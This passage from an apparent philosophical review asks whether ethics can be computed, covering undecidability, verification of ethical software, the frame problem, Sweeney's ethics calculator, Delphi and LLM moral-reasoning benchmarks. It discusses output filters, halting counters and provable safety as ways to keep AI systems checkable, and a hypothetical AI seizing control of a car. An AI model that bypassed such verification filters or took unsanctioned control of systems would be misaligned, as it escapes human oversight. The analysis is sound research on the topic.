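*The Halting Problem and The Moral Arbitrator* (2016), a blog post, adapts Turing's proof to people. An arbitrator reads a description of the world and of an action, then presses a green button if nothing immoral will happen and a red one otherwise. A contrarian plans to do something immoral if the arbitrator presses green and nothing if the arbitrator presses red. When he asks the arbitrator about this plan, either button gives the wrong answer.

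The argument assumes that the contrarian can always find something immoral to do, and that doing nothing is never immoral. The post's author also admits that the argument isn't specific to morality. The same trick works on anyone who has to predict whether a door will be opened, if the person who can open it hears the prediction and is determined to prove it wrong.

The arbitrator has to predict what the contrarian will do, whereas an ethical function evaluates a list of options. If the contrarian can either steal a patient's purse or go home, the function can label the theft forbidden and going home permitted, and both labels remain correct whatever he does after reading them.

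The difficulty returns when the right option depends on how someone will react to the verdict. Suppose the patient is determined to do the opposite of whatever the hospital's program predicts. If the staff tell her it predicts she will agree to the antibiotics, she will refuse them. They could avoid this by keeping the prediction from her, unless she had a copy of the program and could run it herself.

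The arbitrator could also have a third button for "don't know", but even a truthful system with this option can't answer some questions that have answers. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a version of this with a time limit. One can write a program that stops within the limit if the system answers that it won't, and otherwise doesn't stop in time. That answer would be false, so a system that never gives false answers can't give it, and the program doesn't stop in time. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly as long as the time limit.

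The arbitrator in the blog post is a person, and he is as easy for the contrarian to defeat as a machine would be. The example therefore doesn't show that people can see truths that machines can't.

Englert and colleagues decline to say whether a human guard could always judge the engineer's code correctly. Fox gives a reason to doubt it. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs every physical system. A quantum computer can simulate any such system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though much more slowly. So no physical system, including a brain, should be able to compute anything that a Turing machine can't. This is a hypothesis about physics that nobody can prove mathematically. But even if brains can do something uncomputable, someone would still have to show that guards use that ability to judge railway software.

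### Checking every machine and checking one

The halting problem also limits how people can check a finished ethical function. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to any pattern of inputs and outputs that some programs have and others don't. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever recommends force against a competent adult.

Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, argues from the halting problem that no procedure lets developers or regulators always tell in advance whether an AI system will follow an ethical norm, but accepts that they can tell for some systems. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) goes further, arguing from Rice's theorem that guarantees about aligned behaviour can never be total. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue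 from undecidability that perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI agents is unattainable.

These stronger conclusions don't follow from undecidability alone. A program that prints "ask a doctor" on every input never recommends force, and anyone can verify this for every input by reading its one line of code. The program isn't very useful, but it shows that people can build a program they can check even though no method can check all programs.

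Fox makes a different objection. Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, and two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds. If being moral requires being reasonably quick, the theorem doesn't settle whether an algorithm can identify moral machines. Fox is right about the theorem, but the engineer's controllers were all quick, and still no algorithm could identify the safe ones. A fixed deadline, like the one second available to the bus, makes checking possible. In a fixed number of steps a program can read only a fixed number of symbols, so it can distinguish only finitely many inputs, and a checker can try them all.

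Melo and colleagues recommend building machines that are certain to halt so that people can check them in this way. If each input consists of L yes-or-no answers, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. A hospital form with 40 yes-or-no questions has about 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers, and a computer that tested a million per second would finish in under 13 days. Melo and colleagues suggest that checking about 2⁸⁰ possibilities is still tractable, which seems optimistic because it would take 38 million years at a billion per second.

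They also warn that a loop can undo the guarantee, because an agent program that keeps calling a language model may never stop, even if the model stops after every reply. They propose a counter that halts the whole system after a set number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this allows us to check only one finite machine at a time. No algorithm can certify that a safety property holds across all possible finite machines, and checking even one may take impossibly long. The time needed is a serious practical problem. The lack of a general algorithm matters less to a hospital, which needs to check only the machine it is about to use.

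Gumbau Mezquita also considers machines that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether a safe version will turn itself into another safe version. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify a machine as permanently safe only once it has stopped changing what it does. But again, guarantees may be possible in particular cases even without a general method. Suppose every recommendation has to pass through a small, verified program that removes the word "force", and the rest of the machine can't alter or bypass that program. The machine could then rewrite everything else any number of times without ever printing that recommendation.

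### Defaults and proofs

Melo and colleagues propose a more general filter of this kind. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default that the judge approves. As long as the machine and the judge both halt, every output that reaches the user has passed the judge's check.

This works well for a narrow rule. For ethics as a whole, the judge would have to be the ethical function people are trying to find. Melo and colleagues agree that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. The filter also needs an acceptable default for every input, and there isn't one in a dilemma where the judge rejects every option.

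An ethical function could likewise return "not verified" when it runs out of time and leave a default in force. Someone has to choose that default on ethical grounds. For the bus, carrying straight on would be the worst choice. The engineer could be held for life if she had to stay in custody until someone proved her program safe, whereas if she went home without installing it, the railway would only have to do without a new switch.

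Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that the software meets the specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a computer can check a finished one line by line. This requirement puts the burden on the engineer, who can choose to write code that she can prove safe, instead of on the robot, which has to deal with whatever code it receives. A railway switch, for example, doesn't need code that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem, so the engineer can leave it out.

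Any such requirement will reject some safe programs. Suppose every safe controller had a proof of its safety from some fixed set of true axioms. The robot could then alternate between testing the next input and checking the next possible proof, starting with the shortest. It would eventually find either a dangerous input or a proof of safety, so it would always reach the right decision, which is impossible. An engineer may therefore write a safe controller, be unable to prove it safe, and have to write another. A proof also covers only what is in the specification. A proof that the switch never sends a train onto a closed track, for example, doesn't show that workers who step onto an open track are safe.

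Englert and colleagues worry that governments will misuse their result. If an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, its owners might call the crime a "provably unavoidable exception". But the theorem doesn't make any particular killing unavoidable. A weapon can be built to hold fire when it can't verify its target in time, so if it shoots instead, someone chose to build it that way.

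## Describing a real situation so that a function can judge it

The proof that Englert and colleagues want from manufacturers would establish what a program does with its inputs, but not that the inputs are true. An ethical function works from a description of a situation, so the full procedure is

verdict = f(d(world), options, goal state)

where *d* is whatever turns the world into a description. If *d* goes wrong, even a flawless *f* can return the wrong verdict. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, objects that researchers have concentrated on *f* and assumed that a robot will already have the answers to questions such as "Is that soldier surrendering?"

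On a real ward, the patient might have a temperature of 39.5 °C and have refused the antibiotics in the morning but accepted them at noon. At six she pulls her arm away from the nurse and mutters "Leave it." Nobody has recorded why she changed her mind either time. Her daughter is sitting by the bed and wants the staff to go ahead.

| What a function needs to know | What the ward has |
|---|---|
| Is she competent to decide? | A high temperature, and a note from the morning that calls her "a bit muddled" |
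| Is this a refusal? | "Leave it", which could mean the drug or her arm |
| Is the decision her own? | A daughter who disagrees with her and arrived just before she accepted the drug |
| How much harm would the drug prevent? | A blood test that will come back tomorrow |
| Who else is affected? | The daughter, the night staff, and the patients in the next beds if the infection can spread |

MedEthEx can't use any of this until someone turns it into scores, including the autonomy score that can decide its verdict.

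### Words that run out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this uncertainty about where a word applies "open texture". If a council defined a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the rule would also ban a child's battery-powered toy jeep. "Refusal" is open-textured too. If the hospital defines it as a spoken or written "no", the definition leaves out the patient pulling their arm away but includes a "no" from someone who thinks the nurse is a burglar.

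*Is Computer Ethics Computable?* (Lanzarone and Gobbo, 2008) uses the park example for a different problem, that rules have exceptions. A fire engine is certainly a vehicle, but the rule shouldn't keep it out. A program can handle this with a default rule, like those in GRACE, if someone has listed the exception. Such a rule doesn't help with the toy jeep, where it is unclear whether the park rule applies at all.

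Lanzarone and Gobbo compare two ways of formalising ethics. In the axiomatic approach, programmers write rules and the machine derives its behaviour from them, while in the situated approach, the machine learns good behaviour from its surroundings. In an example they take from Hart, one parent tells his son that men and boys must take off their hats before entering a church, and another takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The first boy may wonder if a hood counts as a hat, and the second may wonder if he has to use the same hand as his father. They conclude that a machine needs both rules and examples, because rules alone don't show whether their terms fit a particular case, and examples alone don't carry over to new cases.

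### Words that already contain a verdict

Suppose that a function forbids coercion, and that the daughter told her mother, "If you won't take the drug, I'm not coming back." On one common view, a threat coerces someone only if carrying it out would wrong her. On this view, the daughter coerced her mother into accepting the drug if she owes her visits, but if she is free to stop visiting, her mother made an unpleasant choice herself. Even with a recording of every word, the staff couldn't tell whether the mother was coerced until they had decided what daughters owe their mothers.

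Philosophers call words like "coerced" and "cruel" thick because they both describe and evaluate. A person can cause pain without being cruel, as dentists do. Explaining one thick word may only lead to another, as Roberts argued about supervenience.

Thick terms can make a program look more capable than it is. Lanzarone and Gobbo wrote a short program that evaluates people who injure someone or lie. It counts a harmful act as wrong unless it was a reaction that had an acceptable motive and wasn't disproportionate. The program correctly excuses someone who fights back against an attacker, and someone who lies to save a friend from a false accusation. But Lanzarone and Gobbo had typed in which motives are acceptable and which reactions are disproportionate, so the program only had to apply the rule to those judgments.

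Test cases for AI models often contain the same kind of help. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) calls their moral features "pre-highlighted". The test writers cut the background clutter, choose verbs such as "steal" and "save", and finish with a forced choice. Readers also assume that whatever is left matters, since people usually mention things for a reason. "An adult patient refuses antibiotics" is pre-highlighted because whoever wrote it had already decided that the muttering was a refusal.

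### Knowing what to ignore

Anyone who describes the ward leaves out nearly everything, including the colour of the curtains. The frame problem, as philosophers use the term, is how to ignore irrelevant facts without first considering each of them. (The name comes from a narrower puzzle in logic about how to state that an action leaves most of the world unchanged.) A list of irrelevant facts won't solve it, because whether a fact is relevant depends on other facts. The weather is irrelevant to the patient's refusal unless a storm is about to close the road to the only hospital that could save her if she got worse. If her notes contain 200 facts, there are 19,900 pairs to consider and over 1.3 million groups of three.

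The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with three robots. The first pulls a wagon out of a room to rescue its spare battery, but doesn't work out that the bomb on the wagon will come with it. The second tries to work out every consequence and is still busy with irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off. The third knows it should ignore irrelevant consequences, but spends its time listing the ones to ignore.

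Briggs shows that a robot can break even a single, trivial moral rule if nobody has told it what its actions will cause. The robot must not knock down a tower of drink cans that doesn't belong to its operator, and the red tower belongs to someone who is away. It refuses the command "Knock down the red tower." But if the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the tower, because nobody gave it the rule that driving into a tower knocks it over. The programmer can add that rule, but will then need others for a red tower hidden behind a green one, and for a green tower that would topple onto the red one. The list gets much longer if the robot can also throw and repaint things, and checking for every possible trick before moving may leave it almost unable to move.

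Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by programmable rules, but decades of work on this approach have not solved the frame problem. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue that this failure supports the particularists' claim that no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures morality. They also argue that people don't need such principles to become morally competent.

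Their second conclusion is easier to accept than their first. Like McDowell's virtuous person, people may judge well without applying principles, even if the principles exist. The frame problem is also mainly a problem for programs that rely on hand-written rules about what is relevant. A neural network's rules are for multiplying and adding numbers, and it can learn to respond to a storm warning without containing a sentence about storms. So the failure of hand-written rules doesn't show that relevance is uncomputable.

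Nobody has a general method for finding the morally relevant features of a situation. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that a system would have to recognise whether each feature of its context is morally relevant in that case, and how it affects the result. *Position* (2026) reports that existing methods for finding these features are task-specific, and that evaluations can only test for features their designers thought of.

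### False and missing facts

Even if a function needs only the right facts to judge correctly, people may give it the wrong ones. The next version of Briggs's robot can understand speech and accepts everything it is told. The operator tells it that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green, so it knocks the tower down. An improved version relies on its own sensors over the operator's word, but when he says that the owner has given him the tower, it knocks the tower down again. The third version stops accepting what the operator says as soon as he gives an unethical order. This stops a liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest operator who mixed up two towers, because it won't accept his correction.

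The staff face the same difficulty with the daughter. If she says "Mum told me she wants it", she may be reporting a conversation, misremembering one or making it up. Automatically believing or ignoring her would be a bad policy, so the function needs an estimate of what she knows and wants.

Sometimes the facts come from a machine. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, describe the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report any apparent launch to his superiors. He doubted that the alert could have passed nearly thirty levels of checks so quickly, and radar operators weren't reporting anything, so he reported a malfunction, and he was right. Seo and Thorson think that some set of rules must exist that would reproduce his decision,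 but they ask how a programmer could have identified it in advance.

Other facts are unavailable. The blood test results won't be back until tomorrow, and no test will ever show directly whether the patient is afraid. Ethics shares this problem with medicine, where doctors make diagnoses without all the facts every day. A function can use probabilities in place of missing facts, as long as someone knows which facts are missing.

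### The regress argument

These difficulties suggest an argument that no function could ever do the whole job:

1. A function can be relied on for correct verdicts only if its input contains the morally relevant features of the situation.
2. Picking out those features takes moral judgement.
3. So someone or something must exercise moral judgement before the function runs.
4. If another function does this, it needs an input of its own, and steps 1 to 3 apply to it as well.
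5. So either the series of functions never ends, or it starts with a moral judgement that no function made.

If this is right, an ethical function presupposes the very thing it was meant to supply.

Seo and Thorson describe a similar series. Someone who follows the rule "Pay for items before taking them out of a shop" first has to recognise that she is in a shop. That may involve many further rules, most of which she isn't aware of, so "it's rules all the way down." They think each of these steps is a computation, and they don't conclude that the task is impossible. They worry more about how anyone could tell whether a machine's rules are the ones people meant.

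I think the argument fails at step 4. An input can contain the relevant features without anyone having picked them out. A video of the ward includes the patient's arm, the daughter's threat and the curtains, and nothing in it marks the threat as important. Someone has to select a little by pointing the camera at the bed, but the series of functions can start from the video. A program that recognises faces likewise starts from pixels, without anyone marking where the nose is.

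Steps 1 to 3 are still a good objection to presenting a program like MedEthEx as a complete ethical function. For a machine to do all of the ethical analysis, both *d* and *f* have to contain moral judgement, and people would have to check both.

### What a hospital could do

One response is to restrict the function to cases whose relevant features are known. MedEthEx covers only refusals by competent adults, but someone has to decide whether a feverish, confused woman is competent. The hospital could choose a boundary that is easier to check, such as a temperature below 38 °C. The function would then pass this patient to a doctor without returning a verdict. This is safe enough, but it gives staff no help in the kind of case where they most want it.

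The hospital could instead have a nurse code each case. This keeps a person's judgement where it is needed, and the function still weighs the coded features consistently. But suppose two nurses separately code the same fifty patients, all of whom refuse something that would prevent serious harm, and disagree about whether ten of them are fully autonomous. For those ten, MedEthEx's verdict will depend on which nurse codes the case. A nurse who knows how the program works can also choose the score that produces the verdict she wants.

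A program could learn the coding from past cases. In the method that Lanzarone and Gobbo describe, the program starts with general rules, such as that people who hate someone and have a weapon kill that person, that depressed people hate themselves, and that a gun is a weapon. Given that John is depressed and has bought a gun, it proves from these rules that he kills himself, and concludes that any depressed person who buys a gun will do the same. This conclusion is false because the starting rules are false, but the example shows how the method replaces vague terms like "hate" and "weapon" with facts that are easier to check. To cover sleeping pills as well, the program has to generalize from "weapon" to "dangerous object", which it does only if someone has specified that this step is allowed, so a person still makes the decision about open texture.

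Lanzarone and Gobbo conclude that ethics is probably uncomputable in general, because no finite set of axioms captures it, but that learning can make part of it computable. This reason isn't sufficient, because a program might still be able to generate the infinitely many axioms, as with Holton's principles. Their suggestion to use learning doesn't depend on that argument, and newer methods of learning need far fewer hand-written rules. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), for instance, has language models look for the morally relevant features in a story that also contains irrelevant details, such as ticking clocks and creaking chairs.

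Finally, the function could prompt for more information before it returns an answer. Briggs suggests that the robot check whether the operator knows the rule about towers, realises that his command would break it, and still wants to go ahead. An honest operator will say "Oh, right. Sorry", but a dishonest one can lie about this too.

A function can also calculate when a question is worth asking. Suppose the staff should accept the patient's refusal if she is competent and treat her if she isn't. They give the right response 10 points and the wrong one 0, and think there is a 60% chance that she is competent. Accepting her refusal now scores 6 on average. An assessment that settled the matter would raise this to 10, so it is worth doing unless the delay does more than 4 points of harm. If they were already 95% sure she was competent, the assessment would be worth at most half a point. But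 the function can only evaluate questions about things it represents. If the patient's brother died after taking the same antibiotic, and the form has no place for that, the calculation won't prompt anyone to ask about him.

### The ethics calculator

Sean Sweeney's *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* describes a calculator that lists the ways each option would create or destroy value, gives each one a numerical weight, and recommends the option with the best total. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly human abilities across most tasks.) Sweeney chose the weights by "feel". *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator* lists 55 types of change, which can be combined to describe complicated acts. Arson, for example, consists of damaging property, violating a right to property, going against one's conscience and setting a bad example, plus any pain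 or deaths it causes. Several entries contain thick terms, which both describe and evaluate, such as actions that "needlessly" hurt someone's reputation or "deservedly" improve it.

Sweeney found rights the hardest part to get right. *A Utilitarian Framework with an Emphasis on Self-Esteem* gives this equation for the weight of a person's right to life:

weight = 1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

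Here *h* is how far the person is already in danger, from 0 to 1, and *c* is how culpable they are for being in danger. Weights are measured roughly in typical lives. Someone completely out of danger has a weight of 1,000,000, and someone fully in danger through no fault of their own has a weight of 100. Under these weights, a bystander should not divert a trolley from five people to one innocent person, because even the lower weight is far more than five.

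*Developing a Calculable Conscience for AI* adds levels of blame. For example, an AI might be able to take remote control of a car whose highly distracted driver is about to hit one or more pedestrians, and steer it into a barrier, injuring the driver instead. High distraction reduces the weight of the driver's rights to about 3, while each pedestrian the AI fails to save counts as 1. The AI therefore lets the car hit one pedestrian, but steers into the barrier to save four. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the driver means to hit the pedestrians, which would reduce the weight to 0.01, it uses the average of the two weights, 1.505, and steers into the barrier to save two.

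Finding the inputs to Sweeney's equation is harder than doing the arithmetic. Under his standard assumptions, driving with "poorly maintained equipment" leaves the weight of a driver's rights almost unchanged at about 91,000, but if the equipment is "egregiously" poorly maintained, the weight falls to about 3. Whether the AI should sacrifice the driver to save four people, or only to save more than 91,000, therefore depends on whether the poor maintenance of the brakes counts as egregious. The equation is also most sensitive where people are least able to estimate its inputs. Raising *h* from 0 to 0.0001 halves the weight. Sweeney acknowledges that he hasn't yet worked out how to assign exact values to *h* and *c*.

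He uses an equation of the same form for the right not to have one's body interfered with, and it gives a strange result for the patient. The infection puts her in harm's way, and if she understands the danger and refuses the drug anyway, she is presumably more culpable for being in danger than if she were delirious. A higher *c* means a lower weight, so the calculator would give her less protection from a forced injection when she knows what she is doing. Her case fits the definitions of the equation's variables, but they were designed for cases about trolleys and villains.

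One reader of the *Update* objected that the code was "just a bunch of hard-coded suggestively-named variables" with nothing to connect them to reality. The calculator would run just as well if the variable for pain were called x7, and its name doesn't help a machine recognise a person in pain. Sweeney replied that he expects the first AGIs to be unable to work out a consistent ethics themselves, but that they could connect a finished calculator to their own picture of the world. In later comments, he suggested that a weaker AI could translate situations into numbers. He argued that since ordinary people can tell what lying and stealing are, an AI with ordinary abilities should manage the translation with some accuracy.

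That is a reasonable answer for lying and stealing. It doesn't work for *h* and *c*, because ordinary people have no practice judging whether someone is 0% or 0.01% in harm's way. An AI could produce a number, but nobody could check it until Sweeney had decided what the right number would be.

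## Functions learned from human judgements, and how to check them

Sweeney hoped that a machine would one day turn situations into numbers for his calculator. People now skip that step and describe situations to large language models in words. A nurse can describe the ward, including the fever, the daughter and the muttered "Leave it", and get a page of ethical analysis in seconds.

A language model is a program that calculates, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It adds one of them to the text and repeats the calculation until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. With a length limit, it always halts. Many models choose the next word partly at random, so the same description can produce two different verdicts. The input fully determines the output if the model always chooses the most probable word, or if the random numbers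 are counted as part of the input. In both cases, the model computes a function from untidy descriptions to ethical analyses.

People have built a computable function that takes a real case and returns ethical analysis, which answers one version of the question. It is much better than a program that prints "permitted" for every input, because its analysis changes with the case and is often sensible. It also weakens the regress argument, since nobody has to mark the relevant features before the model runs. But this doesn't show that the verdicts are right, and the standard behind them isn't written anywhere in the code.

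### Where the goal went

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that language models acquired at least some moral reasoning from a more general kind of training than researchers had expected. Researchers had long thought a machine would need a moral theory written in code, or some way of learning values from people's choices. In this training, developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it on examples of good answers and on the preferences of human raters who compare its answers. Some also write down principles and train the model towards answers that fit them. The people who chose the texts, hired the raters and wrote the guidance therefore set the goal.

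Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, give a standard formula for training a model directly on judgements. If raters give judgements j₁, j₂ and so on about situations s₁, s₂ and so on, training reduces the total

−log p(j₁ | s₁) − log p(j₂ | s₂) − …

where p(j | s) is the probability that the model assigns to the judgement the rater actually gave. Suppose ten raters consider the forced injection, and seven call it wrong while three call it okay. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 has a total of 7.6 (using natural logarithms), and one that gives it 0.7 has a total of 6.1, which is the lowest possible. So training pushes the model towards the raters' actual split. But if the program then prints the more probable answer, it prints "wrong" every time, and the three dissenters have no effect on the output.

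Something like this may help explain a finding reported in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, people's preferences are a matter of degree, while language models' are almost deterministic.

If the hospital replaced the ten raters with ten people whose relatives had died after refusing treatment, the same code would probably learn a different function.

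### METHAD and Delphi

Earlier systems learned from judgements about ethics alone. METHAD, which Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) presented in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, advises on whether to start, continue or stop a treatment. Its inputs include the treatment's likely good and bad effects, the patient's age and capacity to decide, and whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life (*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*).

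METHAD puts these into a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram in which every fact or concept has a value and every arrow between them has a weight. The program repeatedly recalculates each value from the values that feed into it. Some of the concepts are beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy. The final recommendation is a number between 0 (against the treatment) and 1 (in favour). Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on 69 published cases from clinical ethics committees, whereas MedEthEx was trained on four.

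IEAI's *METHAD*, the project's web page at an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes a plan to use cases where people already agree on what is permissible, then compare the system's advice on similar cases with experts' judgements. This is a sensible way to test a prototype, but success on such cases is weak evidence of how well the system would handle the ones that committees argue over. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, Meier says the team never meant to build a product that would replace human decisions.

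Delphi had a far wider scope, returning a judgement on almost anything people typed. The Allen Institute for AI put the first version online in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study published later in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, explains that the researchers started with UNICORN, a language model for answering common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came mainly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks.

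Delphi labels killing a bear to save a child "it's okay" and killing a bear to please a child "it's wrong". It labels throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude". On examples held out of its training data, Delphi matched the raters 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4 when neither was given examples. This measure counts "good" and "up to you" as one category and "bad" as the other, so tossing a coin would match about half the time. When trained on only a thousandth of the data, fewer than 2,000 judgements, Delphi still reached 86.9%. This is good evidence that these raters' verdicts follow a pattern a program can learn, whether or not the verdicts are right.

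Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, but with about 6% of those about economic groups such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The original wording can also be read as a claim about whether people have these rights in practice, so some of the disagreement may not have been a moral judgement.

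### Whether averaged opinion is ethics

Talat and colleagues object to the whole approach of learning ethics from people's judgements. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a measurable weight, but they deny that morality has anything comparable to measure. An average of moral opinions mostly reflects the status quo, including majority prejudices such as those against Roma people in parts of Europe. A Delphi trained on the opinions of a slave-owning society would presumably have defended slavery.

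They add that societies improve their ethics through argument and dissent, and that people can't argue with an average of judgements. The training data also mix different kinds of advice. Delphi's output was "you shouldn't" for both drinking coffee while pregnant and drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first is a question of health and the second of religious rules.

Jiang and colleagues concede much of this in their 2025 study. They describe Delphi as a prediction of what particular people would judge, don't endorse those judgements, and write that Delphi is not ready to be "an authoritative guide" for people's decisions. They defend learning from many people's examples because it gives researchers less opportunity to impose their own values. To correct the crowd's prejudices, they follow the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethical theory must "work from both ends" by letting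 general principles and particular judgements correct each other.

Retraining the model on new judgements of about 78,000 queries reduced its disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. People had typed these queries into the online version, and many were about race and gender.

The other system breaks an event into parts and evaluates each part with both Delphi and rules such as "do not kill" from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It then looks for the set of judgements that best satisfies the logical constraints between them. It classifies "mass genocide for greater good" as bad. It was 3.7% more accurate than plain Delphi on morally charged trick questions, but 2% less accurate on ordinary ones.

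Talat and colleagues argue that a program which prints moral judgements is prescribing behaviour, whatever its makers intended. They are right about an output like "it's rude", but the programmers could fix much of this by printing "most of our raters would call this rude", just as a hospital could print its goal beside each verdict. Appealing to principles answers the objection less completely, because someone had to choose Gert's rules over other people's, and that choice depends on the researchers' own values.

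### Comparing models with people and with ethicists

Testers have to rely on indirect evidence to check a learned function, because nobody has a trusted procedure for ethics to compare it with. The 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed mostly tested whether models match human judgements.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' judgements with the 40 million decisions that the Moral Machine collected from people, and found that agreement rose steadily with model size. This agreement does not show that the models' judgements are right. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that agreement also varies with the language of the question.

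Professional ethicists may be a better standard, since they have thought harder about the cases. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of models' healthcare decisions, cites research in which people rated models' advice on real dilemmas above that of professional ethicists. However, these ratings measure how good the advice seems, and fluent writing can make poor advice seem good.

*MoReBench* (2025) tests the reasoning more directly. Experts wrote and weighted 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 cases, and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each case. For the patient who refuses antibiotics, one criterion might be whether the answer considers that her fever has affected her judgement. An automated judge then decides whether a model's answer meets each criterion. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75%.

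Zhu and Lazar suspected that the test was unfair, because a good essay doesn't mention everything that matters. They gave the models the same task as the philosophers, which was to write the criteria, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered. These are some of the results for 100 cases:

| Model | Philosophers' criteria covered by the model's list | Score for its ordinary answer |
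|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

They also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were tied to one line of argument, which broke the benchmark's own rule. GPT-5.4 flagged and rewrote these criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. In total, 44% of the criteria were reworded. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

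Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the low scores came partly from the marking, but the case that models reason well is weaker. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, gave much worse ordinary answers than Gemini, yet its list covered more of the philosophers' criteria. This suggests that listing considerations is much easier than weighing them. More general criteria are also easier to meet, so the rewriting would probably have raised scores even if the original criteria had been fine. AI models also did all the judging, and GPT-5.4 rewrote criteria that other models then used to mark GPT-5.4's own answers.

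Zhu and Lazar compared the lists of 11 models with the philosophers' lists across 100 cases. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. The largest group of points found only in the models' lists (2,559) concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting both sides fairly. The philosophers were slightly ahead on consequences, harms and benefits.

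Nobody asked the philosophers to write ordinary answers to the same cases. As Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, we therefore cannot tell whether a human expert would score above or below 60%.

### The same case in different words

Another test, which needs no experts, is to change the details of a case and compare the verdicts. The verdict should stay the same when only irrelevant details change, and it should be able to change when something important does. A tester has to try both kinds of change, because a program that always prints "permitted" passes the first half of the test.

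In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2). For each of four scenarios, they wrote three questions in the spirit of deontology, three of utilitarianism and three of virtue ethics. People and Gemini-based programs then translated the models' answers into logical formulas so that the researchers could look for contradictions between answers within each group of questions.

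The study reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from one scenario, in which seven of nine pairs of answers were contradictory. Across all scenarios and theories, its tables show 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

Even this figure may be too high. In the scenario with the 78% rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. In both Llama answers printed in the study, the lie may be compassionate. Whether it is correct depends on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. The researchers count these as conflicting because the two conditions aren't identical, but a person could easily hold both views.

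In another scenario, a manager must divide money between busy and quiet libraries. In one of the utilitarian questions, the quiet branches would gain more from the money, while in another, dividing it evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should respond differently to the two. Testers have to decide what matters before they can call a change irrelevant, and that decision is itself an ethical judgement.

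Zhu and Lazar cite stronger evidence of instability from Shaw and colleagues, who found that incidental emotional details could shift models' judgements by more than 30% even when the right answer was fairly clear.

Pictures can have a similar effect. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models the same dilemmas as plain text, as a drawn scene with the text inside it, and as the model's own caption of the drawing. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash, LLaMA-3.2-90B, LLaVA-v1.6-34B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The drawings showed the same situation as the text, so they shouldn't have changed the verdict.

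With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting was about 0.1 if acting would kill ten people to save one, and 0.6 if it would kill one to save ten. With the drawing, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers were. LLaVA's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 with text to nearly 1 with drawings. Captions gave much the same results as text, so the extra detail didn't cause the difference. All the models could read the words in the drawings.

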